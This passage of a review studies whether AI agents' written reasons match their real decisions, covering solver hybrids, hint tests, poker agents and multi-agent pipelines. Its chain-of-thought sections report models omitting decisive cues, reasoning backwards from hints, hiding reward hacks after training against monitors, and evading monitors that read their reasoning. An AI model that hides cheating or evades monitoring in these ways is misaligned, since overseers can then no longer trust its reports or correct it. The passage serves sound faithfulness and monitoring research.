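An inspector might also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. To answer, the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without moving the rover, then reports which condition blocked the plan. This dry run shows what the agent would do if given the instruction, which an ordinary trace does not, and it uses the same reasoning procedure that controls the rover. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed this system but not yet built it, and they expect dry runs to require changes to existing agents.

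### VERDICT

VERDICT puts a language model in front of a component that reasons with explicit logic. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces the system, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Language models first turn the trial's criteria into a logical formula φ, built from small conditions such as an age limit or a diagnosis. They then look for each condition in the patient's record and mark it as observed, imputed (filled in under a stated policy for missing information) or unresolved. An invented case shows all three:

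| Condition | Trial requires | Patient's record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 or over | 62 | Observed |
| Cancer stage | IV | III | Observed |
| Active infection | None | Not mentioned | Imputed as absent |
| Kidney function | Above a set level | Not measured | Unresolved |

Let S be the observed and imputed values joined by "and". A program called a solver then checks whether any assignment of values makes φ ∧ S true. The patient is eligible if and only if the solver finds one. Here none exists, because the trial requires stage IV and S contains stage III. The solver returns this derivation with the decision.

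A second kind of solver finds what would reverse the decision. It must satisfy φ while dropping as few of the values in S as possible. In this case it drops only the cancer stage, which is therefore the pivotal condition. The same computation assigns the unresolved kidney function a value that φ allows, and VERDICT lists this as an assumption. For an eligible patient, the solver instead looks for the smallest change that would break the trial's requirements. Finally, a language model writes up the results in prose, with instructions not to change the decision.

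Because the solver fills gaps in favour of eligibility whenever it can, a finding of eligibility can depend heavily on assumptions. VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man as eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lungs although his record confirmed only one inclusion criterion, his age. It listed 12 groups of items to check at the first visit. Some listed assumptions may be irrelevant, because the solver assigns values even to conditions that cannot affect the result.

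The paper's main experiment tests whether the stated reasons determine the decision. For each rejected patient, a language model edited the record so that the system's reasons for rejection no longer held. A second model checked the edit, and the researchers ran the system again. Systems that used only language models changed their decision in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. One system's rate rose only from 48.9% to 57.7% when its prompt included an explicit question about what would have to change.

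VERDICT's decision changes in 100% of cases by construction if the edit is made directly in the formula. When the system had to read the edited record afresh, its decision changed in 327 of 388 cases, or 84.3%. The gap comes from the language-model steps, including the editing. The true rate is uncertain because a clinician who checked 15 of VERDICT's edited records judged only seven valid. Adjusting for this gives 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%. The experiment covered only changes from ineligible to eligible, and most of the comparison systems ran on GPT-4.1, which is much less capable than current models.

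*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* also compares accuracy using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed patients and wrongly included ones. On 363 patient–trial pairs with official human judgments, VERDICT scored 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, against 0.776 for the best system without a solver, so making the steps readable did not lower accuracy here. Even when the researchers applied the policy for missing information to each condition in advance, the language-model systems reached the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases. A clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to one rival's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and to another's in 11 of 16, with two ties. The reviewing clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

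### A monitor that logs a change of rule

In other hybrids, a language model still makes the decision, and the surrounding program records certain events that affect it. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. At first, the machine needs objects A and B. After several successes, the rule changes without notice. In the hardest version, the machine then needs C, D and E together. The agent has to report the rule and the objects.

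The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, works through a graph of four states: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. A monitor checks whether a rule that used to work has stopped working. From the tenth step on, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the evidence of such a change from 0 to 10. If the score reaches 6, the program adds a fifth state for investigating the change, notifies the agent and writes the event to the log with its step number.

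Across five sets of runs, the monitor fired before every successful adaptation to a new rule. Alderete and colleagues call its firing a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for adapting. This holds within the monitored agent, but the same model without the graph or monitor found the hard rule in 22 of the 30 runs in which it kept experimenting long enough after the change. So the monitor may have fired on evidence that the model would have responded to anyway.

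Removing the monitor gives better evidence of its effect. The agent submitted its answer right after the change in 14 of 50 runs without the monitor and in 3 of 50 with it. Among runs that continued, accuracy was 93.9% without the monitor and 95.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the logged event helps explain why the agent kept experimenting, but explains little about how the agent found the new rule.

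Alderete and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They say that the design makes the critical event "discrete, locatable, and auditable", not that it makes an opaque system transparent. The cause of the event is also opaque, because an auditor can see the score and the text that Haiku received, but not why that text scored an 8 rather than a 5.

### Where the symbols come from

MYCIN's chains of reasoning ended in "You said so", because a person had read the laboratory result and typed it in. In newer systems, neural networks do much of this work. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (Kiruluta, 2025) claims "a full causal trace of system behavior" for a system that combines decision trees with language models. The trees return the rules they applied, but for the language model the log holds only queries and responses, so it doesn't show how the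 model got from one to the other.

The rover's perception raises the same problem. Luckcuck and colleagues confine machine learning to narrow functions, such as classifying images, so that decisions stay readable. If the classifier mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, "there was an obstacle ahead" is still a faithful explanation of the detour, because the rover detoured on that belief. The operator needs the camera image to discover the mistake, and the design allows the Explainer to show that image.

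Errors in translating language into symbols can be harder to notice. A language model that audited 348 of VERDICT's translated criteria judged 94.3% fully correct. Most of the errors involved negation or how conditions were nested. In at least four of the 40 trials, the translation also lost part of a numerical range, for instance by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "age at least 18". VERDICT could then validly derive that a 70-year-old is eligible for a trial that excludes them. It links each condition to its source text, so a reader can catch this error by comparing the two.

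Translation errors changed 10 of the 363 decisions. Missing information was a larger source of disagreement with the official judgments, accounting for 31 of the 59 disagreements. In those cases VERDICT had parsed the criteria correctly but filled gaps in the patient's record differently from the benchmark. The derivation shows which policy the system applied to a gap but, as with the tetracycline rule, not the reasons for adopting it. A strict policy would reject more patients with sparse records, and *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* calls the choice of policy a value judgment. The paper also warns that a derivation that looks like a proof may lead reviewers to check the extracted evidence less carefully than they would check ordinary prose. It recommends displaying that evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output.

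## Experiments on whether agents' stated reasons are the real ones

In most modular systems, a language model both chooses the action and writes the reasons for it, and no solver or rule engine ensures that the action follows from those reasons. Because the log alone can't show whether the reasons produced the choice, experiments are needed. Researchers can change what the model reads or writes and see whether its answer changes too.

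### Planting a hint

The best-known test plants an influence and checks whether the model admits to it. Researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that points to some answer c. If the model switches to c when the hint is there, the hint presumably made the difference, and a complete account of the answer would mention it. The score is

mention rate = (answers the hint switched to c whose reasoning mentions it) / (all answers the hint switched to c)

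Suppose the lender adds a line to 100 test applications saying that a senior manager expects a refusal. The agent refuses 20 applicants without the line, and those 20 plus 40 more with it. If it mentions the manager in 10 of the 40 new refusals, its mention rate is 25%. A few of those 40 decisions might have changed by chance, so a careful tester also runs the original applications several times to see how often the decisions change without the line.

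*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main experiments on this question. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in their prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When B was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

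Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering, and put a suggested answer directly in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training. Reasoning training seems to have helped. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so their rates are poor estimates for a current agent.

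A low mention rate is good evidence that explanations omit the planted influence. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the other steps in the reasoning may not have mattered and the model may have omitted some other cause. For example, an agent might always mention the manager's note but leave out a postcode that also affected its decision.

### Editing the reasoning

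In another test, researchers delete, paraphrase or corrupt a step in the model's reasoning, let the model continue from the edited text, and record how often the final answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the model didn't need that step.

Lanham and colleagues removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12. It may have memorised the fact, calculated it, or recognised a familiar kind of problem, and when one of these routes fails, another can take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. As with the but-for test and the three invoice reviewers, a step can contribute to an answer that would have been the same without it. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the step was unnecessary in that run.

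When editing a step changes the model's answer, the result is also ambiguous. The edited chain of thought may look unlike anything the model would write, and that alone may make the model behave erratically. According to Barez and colleagues, distinguishing this disturbance from a real effect of the step is an unsolved problem.

An auditor can catch some failures in an ordinary log, without running the model again to test a planted hint or an edited step. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in their reasoning and later used the correct value without comment. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

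Models answer better when they write out their reasoning, but part of the benefit may come from the extra computation involved in producing more text, whatever the text contains. Pfau and colleagues found that models could solve some problems they had previously failed if they first produced meaningless filler such as dots. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Better answers alone therefore don't show that a model relied on the reasoning it wrote.

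### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025, conclude that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless someone verifies it. They set out four conditions for a faithful one:

- The written steps affect the answer (causal relevance).
- The answer depends on those steps, not on an unstated motive (causal dependence).
- The text includes all the important causes (completeness).
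- The steps follow appropriate standards of reasoning, such as logic or law (soundness).

They apply soundness less strictly, because a model's account of its reasoning can be accurate even when the reasoning is bad. The text only has to identify the causes that matter and show how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to describe every internal calculation.

They are partly concerned with how other researchers use these texts. They collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify the claims. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, which they checked more thoroughly than the rest.

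The hint experiments support the claim that convincing reasoning can omit a decisive cause, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary work, where nobody has planted a cause. Barez and colleagues also argue that language models process information along many paths at once, so a text that presents one step after another would leave out most of them. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. By their own definition, a faithful explanation can leave out paths that made little difference, so omitting most paths does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful.

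Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the manager's note might lead the lender's agent to look harder at an applicant's debts. The agent writes that the debts are too high and refuses the loan for that reason, but would approve it if that argument were deleted. The stated reason is then a real cause, and the hint affected the decision through it. This is a good objection to treating every explanation that omits the hint as false. It is less reassuring for the applicant, who would have got the loan without the note. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

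*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) raises a different problem, which is how to decide what counts as a mention. Suppose the agent writes, "A manager expects a refusal, but I am deciding on the debts alone." A keyword search would count this as a mention, but a stricter judge would not, because the sentence denies that the manager's expectation influenced the decision. The choice of classifier can therefore change the measured rate even when the reasoning texts are the same. This makes it risky to compare rates from different studies, and the two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 39% and 59%, may partly reflect such differences in method. Texts that never refer to the hint still count as omissions under any reasonable classifier.

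Other researchers defend chain of thought as a way to monitor models. A monitor can catch an agent planning something harmful if the agent writes down part of the plan, even if it omits much else. On hard tasks, the model may also need the written steps to reach an answer, which would make them among the causes of that answer. Recent tests fit this view. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when told to do so in tests, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

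This suggests that the reasons in agent logs are more trustworthy when the agent would have struggled to do the task without them. A long calculation that the agent had to write out is a better guide than the refund checker's one-line approval. Unfortunately, modular systems often divide work into small, easy steps. Barez and colleagues agree that faithfulness probably varies by task, but testing enough examples of each task takes a lot of resources.

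### Explanations in a card game

Most of these experiments use single questions with fixed answers. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied agents that make a series of decisions and have to respond to one another. Six language models played Texas Hold'em poker against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles of play. Before each move, the agent wrote a short reason and a structured record of its claims about the situation. The game software supplied figures to compare with these claims, such as an estimate of the agent's chance of winning and the price of staying in relative to the money at stake.

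A rule-based program and language models then audited 2,427 explanations. The program looked for contradictions and missing claims, while the language models read the full record of each decision. An explanation counted as rationalised if it contradicted the move or the state of the game, gave an implausible justification, or left out beliefs relevant to the decision.

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the rules | Rationalised, according to language models |
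|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| After three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| After four | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| After five | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as the game grows more complex. But the auditors checked whether the explanation was consistent with the move and the cards, which doesn't show what caused the move. If an agent would have called any bet but wrote that the odds justified calling, its explanation passes whenever the odds happen to be good. An agent that raises because it badly overestimates its hand may fail the check even though it gave its real reason, just as the refund calculator faithfully reported an outdated rule.

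Some of the increase may come from the auditing. The rule-based program flagged all 278 high-risk moves as rationalised, compared with 11% of the others. This suggests that it flagged high-risk moves because of their type, regardless of what the agent had written. These moves also became more common, rising from 9% of decisions before the shared cards to 17% in the last two stages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the language-model auditors were also less reliable in the later stages. Over the whole game, the language models flagged 43% of explanations, about twice the 21% flagged by the rules.

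A separate experiment in *TriEx* does test a cause. Each agent kept numerical profiles of its opponents, with ratings between 0 and 1 for traits such as aggressiveness, and received these profiles as part of its input. The researchers changed one rating p and left the rest of the situation alone:

p′ = σ(logit(p) + δ)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 2.5, a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.92. The researchers repeated each condition 50 times per model and direction, and reran decisions with the original ratings to see how much the moves varied by chance. Changing the aggressiveness rating altered the move in 26% of cases, and the shifts matched the expected direction 89% of the time. For risk tolerance, the figures were 27% and 88%.

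The profiles in the log therefore influence how agents play. An auditor has some reason to believe an agent that cites an opponent's aggressiveness, but to confirm the reason for a particular move, the auditor would have to change the opponent's aggressiveness rating in that hand and see whether the move changes.

### Reasons written to fit an action

The software around the model can also cause a mismatch between an agent's stated reasons and its actions. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulated groups of agents that handle security alerts. Each agent ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it, giving a reason of at most one sentence. In some runs, agents could read the reasons of the partners they had met.

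The study covers 144,356 decisions by agents that were not acting as adversaries. In 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions with visible reasons, the recorded action contradicted the one the agent had argued for. This figure results from how the researchers chose the actions, so it does not prove that agents say one thing and do another.

The model wrote an answer and a reason together, such as "dismiss" followed by a sentence in favour of dismissal. The software did not simply carry out that answer. It looked up how likely the model had been to write each of the two options, scaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and drew the action at random. Before the draw, it adjusted the probability P of dismissal with a temperature setting T of 0.7, which makes the likelier option likelier still:

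P_T = σ(logit(P) / T)

If P is 0.6, the adjusted probability is about 0.64, so even when the model has written "dismiss" and argued for it, the draw will produce "escalate" about 36% of the time. The log will then contain an argument for dismissal beside a decision to escalate. Such conflicts are most likely when the model is nearly undecided, and they don't show whether the original sentence gave the real reason for the original answer.

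The software discarded reasons that conflicted with the drawn action. If partners were supposed to see the reason, it then prompted the model for a new one that fit the action. Among decisions with visible reasons, 11.0% received a replacement, 16.2% ended up with no reason, and about 73% kept their original text. When reasons were hidden, the software requested no replacements, and the mismatch rate was 3.3%.

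Magistrali and Shani call the replacements post hoc justifications. The action already existed when the model wrote them, so they cannot have caused it, but anyone reading the partners' memories may be unable to tell them from the original reasons. A deployed system that rewrites its agents' messages before storing them would create the same confusion, unless its log keeps the discarded text and the order of events.

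An agent's stated reason can affect other agents that read it, even if it played no part in the agent's own decision. In one set of runs, three of the 12 agents were adversaries that always argued for dismissing an alert. The other agents' average probability of dismissal rose by 0.211 when honest agents' reasons were hidden and fell by 0.021 when those reasons were visible. Showing the reasons gave better protection in all eight paired comparisons. This protection was not dependable, because in a later experiment with a different alert, genuine reasons reduced the additional effect of an attack but made agents more likely to dismiss the alert even without an attack.

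### How training changes what agents disclose

A model trained with rewards may learn to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up. In 2025, Baker and colleagues rewarded models partly on how a monitor rated their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to cheat.

Google found a similar effect by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

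Words related to hacking fell by 61% in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking rose by 26% in its solutions. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful for monitoring.

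Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought, their written reasoning. It warns that misleading reasoning may cause investigators to wrongly judge bad behaviour unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the habit of misleading reasoning if developers use this reasoning to start their training.

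Penalizing only the final output may still make a model's reasoning less informative. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a penalty on final outputs that admitted to a form of cheating also removed the admission from the reasoning. The experiments used toy environments, so the size of this effect in large training runs is uncertain.

Training can also make models more open about their reasons. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained a model to acknowledge cues in its prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They then rewarded it for following new cues to wrong answers. The model acknowledged cues 8% of the time before the initial training and 42% after it, and the rate reached 94% after the reward training. Undetected reward hacks made up 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model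 that skipped the initial training.

These gains are large but concern only one kind of influence. Models could also learn to mention every cue, including those that made no difference. Before relying on such reports, a lender would need to test the agent on applications where the manager's note was present but had no effect.

After a task, an agent may also write a report that leaves out an obstacle, such as a missing file that blocked its work. Logs are much more helpful for detecting this omission than for detecting the influence of a manager's note, because a full trace contains the failed tool call but no equivalent entry for the note's influence.

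### Checking reasons against internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can check its written reasoning against them. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer. Someone who saw only the written steps could have mistaken them for an honest attempt with an arithmetic error.

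The same researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the explanation would satisfy most readers, so neither would have prompted anyone to investigate.

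Activation patching can test whether a written step corresponds to something inside the model that affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two versions of a problem, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If activations that correspond to "the debts are too high" affect the later refusal, the written step matches something in the model that helped cause the refusal. Barez and colleagues call such reasoning causal. It may still not be faithful, because it can omit other important causes.

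Models spread information over many components, and patching one can alter more than the researcher intended. Detailed methods take a lot of computation on large models and usually examine one token at a time, whereas a reason may extend over several sentences. Methods that need less computation include probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in the activations. A probe may find the applicant's postcode there even if the model never used it for the decision.

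Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses this idea to detect unfaithful reasoning. The translation gives an auditor a second account of the decision to compare with the agent's own. But it too may be plausible and wrong, so it needs causal tests like any other explanation.

Barez and colleagues group such translation with probes, as efficient methods that give only coarse or correlational evidence. When the translation and the stated reason differ, it is therefore best to check by rerunning the decision with the suspected influence removed.

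## Experiments on explanations from pipelines of several agents

Dividing a task among agents might make the explanation more faithful, because a designer can control what each agent reads. An agent that never receives the manager's note cannot respond to it directly, whatever explanation it later gives. Researchers have tested versions of this idea since 2022, at first by splitting the reasoning of a single model and more recently in pipelines with separate planners, retrievers and checkers.

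### Conclusions drawn without the question

A language model can produce an answer from the question alone and then write reasoning that leads to it. To prevent this, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) divides each step of reasoning between two models. The selection model receives the question and a list of given statements, called the context, and picks the statements it needs. The inference model receives only those statements and draws a conclusion from them. The conclusion joins the context, and the cycle repeats until another model judges that the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. For multiple-choice questions, that model then picks the option closest to the conclusion, without access to the question. *Selection-Inference* (2022), which introduced the split, calls the resulting reasoning causal because the inference step uses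 only the selected statements.

In one example, the question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. From these, the inference model derives that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. The selection model then combines this conclusion with the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the inference model derives that more runways usually mean less congestion. This matches the answer option to build more runways.

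Let C be the context, sₖ the statements selected at step k, and iₖ the conclusion drawn from them. A trace is connected if every statement q in sₖ satisfies

q ∈ C or q = iⱼ for some j < k

so that each step uses only given statements or earlier conclusions. It is valid if, in addition, every iₖ follows logically from sₖ. The design enforces connection because the selection model can only name statements by their labels, and a program fills in the text. It can't enforce logic, since the inference model may still draw a bad conclusion.

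To test whether the systems used their context, Creswell and Shanahan gave them statements from an unrelated problem. On school science questions, a model that wrote a proof and an answer in one go still got 30.0% right, compared with 64.6% with the proper context. It must have reached many of those answers by some means other than the reasoning it wrote. The divided system got 9.4% right with the wrong context and 72.4% with the proper one. Part of this contrast arises because the divided system could decline to answer, which is the desired behavior when the context is irrelevant.

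Dividing the work reduced accuracy only a little. On logic puzzles the full system scored 88.1%, against 65.4% for the model that wrote everything at once. On a harder version of the science questions, with irrelevant statements mixed in, it scored 72.9%. A system that shared the other components and wrote its whole proof at once scored slightly higher, at 76.2%, but it made up facts in 40% of the problems.

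The trace does not show why the selection model chose particular statements. The model receives the question as input, so it could choose statements that lead to an answer it has already predicted. The system also needs someone to supply a suitable context, which is rarely available outside a benchmark.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) brings the idea closer to a modern agent system. When the model is asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it first writes two subquestions about when each band formed. It answers each one in a fresh context without the original question. It then uses the two answers, 1996 and 2004, to answer the original question.

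They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tasks to compare this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. They also applied two of the tests described earlier, corrupting a step of the reasoning and suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
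|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With separate contexts, the model relied more on its written steps and was less easily swayed by a suggestion that it did not mention. Its accuracy was 79.7%, which was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought but higher than with no written reasoning.

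As the middle column shows, subquestions in a single context made the model rely more on its reasoning but also made it more susceptible to the suggestion. The protection against suggestions therefore seems to come from withholding information, not from the question-and-answer format. This protection did not extend to every influence, since the three methods performed about equally well when all the examples in the prompt had "A" as the correct answer.

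Separate contexts did not remove the effect of the suggestion because the model still read the original question when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers. An orchestrator also reads the whole request, decides what to ask each agent and may assemble the result, so bias can enter through it even if every other agent is well isolated.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, from the now outdated generation of Claude 1.3, and further training might have reduced the loss of accuracy. Their tests also show only that the written steps mattered more, not that the explanation was complete.

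### What a rationale changes after a handoff

More recent experiments study the messages that agents send each other. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) tests a pipeline in which a retriever finds evidence, a reasoner proposes an answer with a rationale, and a verifier gives a final answer and states whether that answer is supported. Zhang and Wu held the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the rationale. They used 400 questions that each require several facts to answer, and ran most of the tests with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model.

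The original rationale made almost no difference to accuracy. On the hardest set of questions, the verifier was right 52.0% of the time with it and 51.5% without it. Rewording the rationale also changed little. But when the researchers put a false name, date or conclusion into it, the verifier changed its judgment of support in 34% to 55% of cases and its final answer in only 2% to 30%. Running the same input twice changed the judgment in 1.5% of cases, so chance explains very few of the changed judgments.

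Part of the effect came from the prompt's instruction to check the rationale. When the verifier was asked only about the answer, the false rationales still changed 10% to 22% of the judgments.

At the verifier's step, the rationale mostly affected the verdict, not the answer. It may still have influenced the reasoner's original proposal, which the experiment kept fixed. The resulting log would list a rationale, an answer and a verdict in that order, so an auditor could easily conclude that the rationale led to the answer. A verdict of "unsupported" can also mean either that the answer is wrong or only that the argument for it is wrong. Zhang and Wu separated these two meanings by asking for three judgments on one set of questions. When the rationale contained a false name or date, the verifier called the answer supported in 90% of cases but the rationale faithful to the evidence in only 12%.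 Its overall verdict was also favourable in 12%, so that verdict followed its judgment of the rationale.

Approval from a verifier is weak evidence that a rationale is sound. People who reviewed 42 properly corrupted rationales found that the verifier had accepted 16 of them. Even without tampering, 11 of 100 rationales misrepresented the evidence.

The effect of false rationales depended heavily on the verifier. They changed 75% to 77% of the judgments when the verifier was a Qwen model, 28% when it was Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 2% to 8% when it was DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was perhaps less affected because it worked out for itself what the evidence supported. Traces from these systems would look much alike despite the large differences in how much the rationales influenced the judgments.

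Answers are less stable when an upstream agent passes on a wrong conclusion. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compared five receiving models' answers with and without a message while keeping their own evidence the same. Messages often helped receivers that would otherwise have been wrong, but an incorrect message changed up to 32% of the answers that would have been right. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers audited, the receiver had copied the wrong answer from the message. If such a receiver justifies its answer from its own evidence, the justification probably leaves out the main cause, which is in another agent's log.

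### Intel's assistant for technicians

Experiments with one altered message are easy to interpret, but they are much simpler than most working systems. In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) studied a fuller pipeline at Intel Labs. They tested this prototype assistant for factory technicians on taking apart and assembling toy vehicles.

A lead planner decides which agents to call. Some agents recognise objects and actions in the camera image, others rephrase the question or work out the user's intent, and a retriever searches the assembly instructions. An answer planner then decides whether there is enough information to answer. If so, it calls an agent that writes the answer. Otherwise, it calls one that asks the user for more information. A safety agent checks the response before the user sees it.

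Every agent in a given run used the same language model. The researchers tried six small models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen with 7 and 14 billion, and a version of each that was trained, using DeepSeek's models, to write out its reasoning. They asked 43 questions about each of three toys, such as how to remove the wheels, and 152 broader questions developed with technicians, such as how the system protects privacy.

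Human reviewers and GPT-4o scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct or confusing one, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a dangerous one. They scored the chains of thought on the same scale. The three reasoning models scored significantly lower than their counterparts, and the scores for chains of thought correlated only weakly with the scores for answers. Most chains of thought got 0.5 whether the answer was right or wrong.

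Manuvinakurike and colleagues conclude that chains of thought neither improve the output nor explain it. The weak correlation suggests that someone who reads a thought cannot easily tell whether the answer is right. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a flawed thought can be the true cause of a flawed answer. Most thoughts also got the same score, which limits how strong the correlation could be.

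The scoring was not very reliable. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o and the human reviewers had a kappa of 0.48 on the broader questions and only 0.28 on those about the toys.

One question in the study was "What is the dump box connected to?" The dump box is the part of a toy dump truck that holds the load. The chain of thought first mentions that the conversation refers to a 152-step guide to taking apart and reassembling a toy. It then describes a dump box as "typically" a part of a transmission that holds clutch plates. It concludes that the dump box sits between the toy's motor and its transmission, and the answer repeats this. The assembly instructions don't mention a clutch or a transmission.

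The text shows that the reasoning went wrong in generalizing from this toy to machines, but not why. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that the model may have used a familiar meaning instead of the one in the instructions, or that the retriever may have failed to supply the relevant instructions, so the model relied on general knowledge. The first problem would require a better model or prompt, and the second a better search.

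A full trace could help decide between them. If the answering agent's input included the step that attaches the dump box, retrieval worked and the agent ignored what it received. If that step was missing, the retriever is more likely to be at fault. The chain of thought refers to the guide only as something mentioned in the conversation, which slightly suggests that the instructions themselves were missing.

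In another case, the assistant told a user that it could communicate only in English, although it had answered a test question in German. In its reasoning, it had noted that the context listed only English and inferred that it knew no other language. Manuvinakurike and colleagues treat this as a failure of explanation because the premise was false, the inference hasty and the text too long. The explanation may still be quite useful to an engineer, because if the model did reason this way, adding a list of supported languages to the prompt would probably fix the error.

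The study did not measure whether technicians understood the system better after reading the reasoning. It also did not compare the pipeline with a single model, so it can't show whether dividing the work made the explanations better or worse.

### More clinical detail, less fidelity

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a small medical study, *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. They trained a conventional machine-learning model on 2,353 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would die in hospital, then had a language model explain individual predictions. The explanations came either from a single prompt or from four agents working in sequence, which interpreted the patient's data, applied clinical guidelines, weighed possible causes and wrote the final text.

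To judge fidelity, they used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value that gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. They compared the factors named in an explanation, A, with the three features that had the largest SHAP values for that patient, B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An explanation that names three factors, one of them among the top three features, scores 1/5, or 0.2. Only 14 patients had both a SHAP analysis and usable explanations from each version.

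| Measure | One prompt | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three features (0 to 1) | 0.171 | 0.077 |
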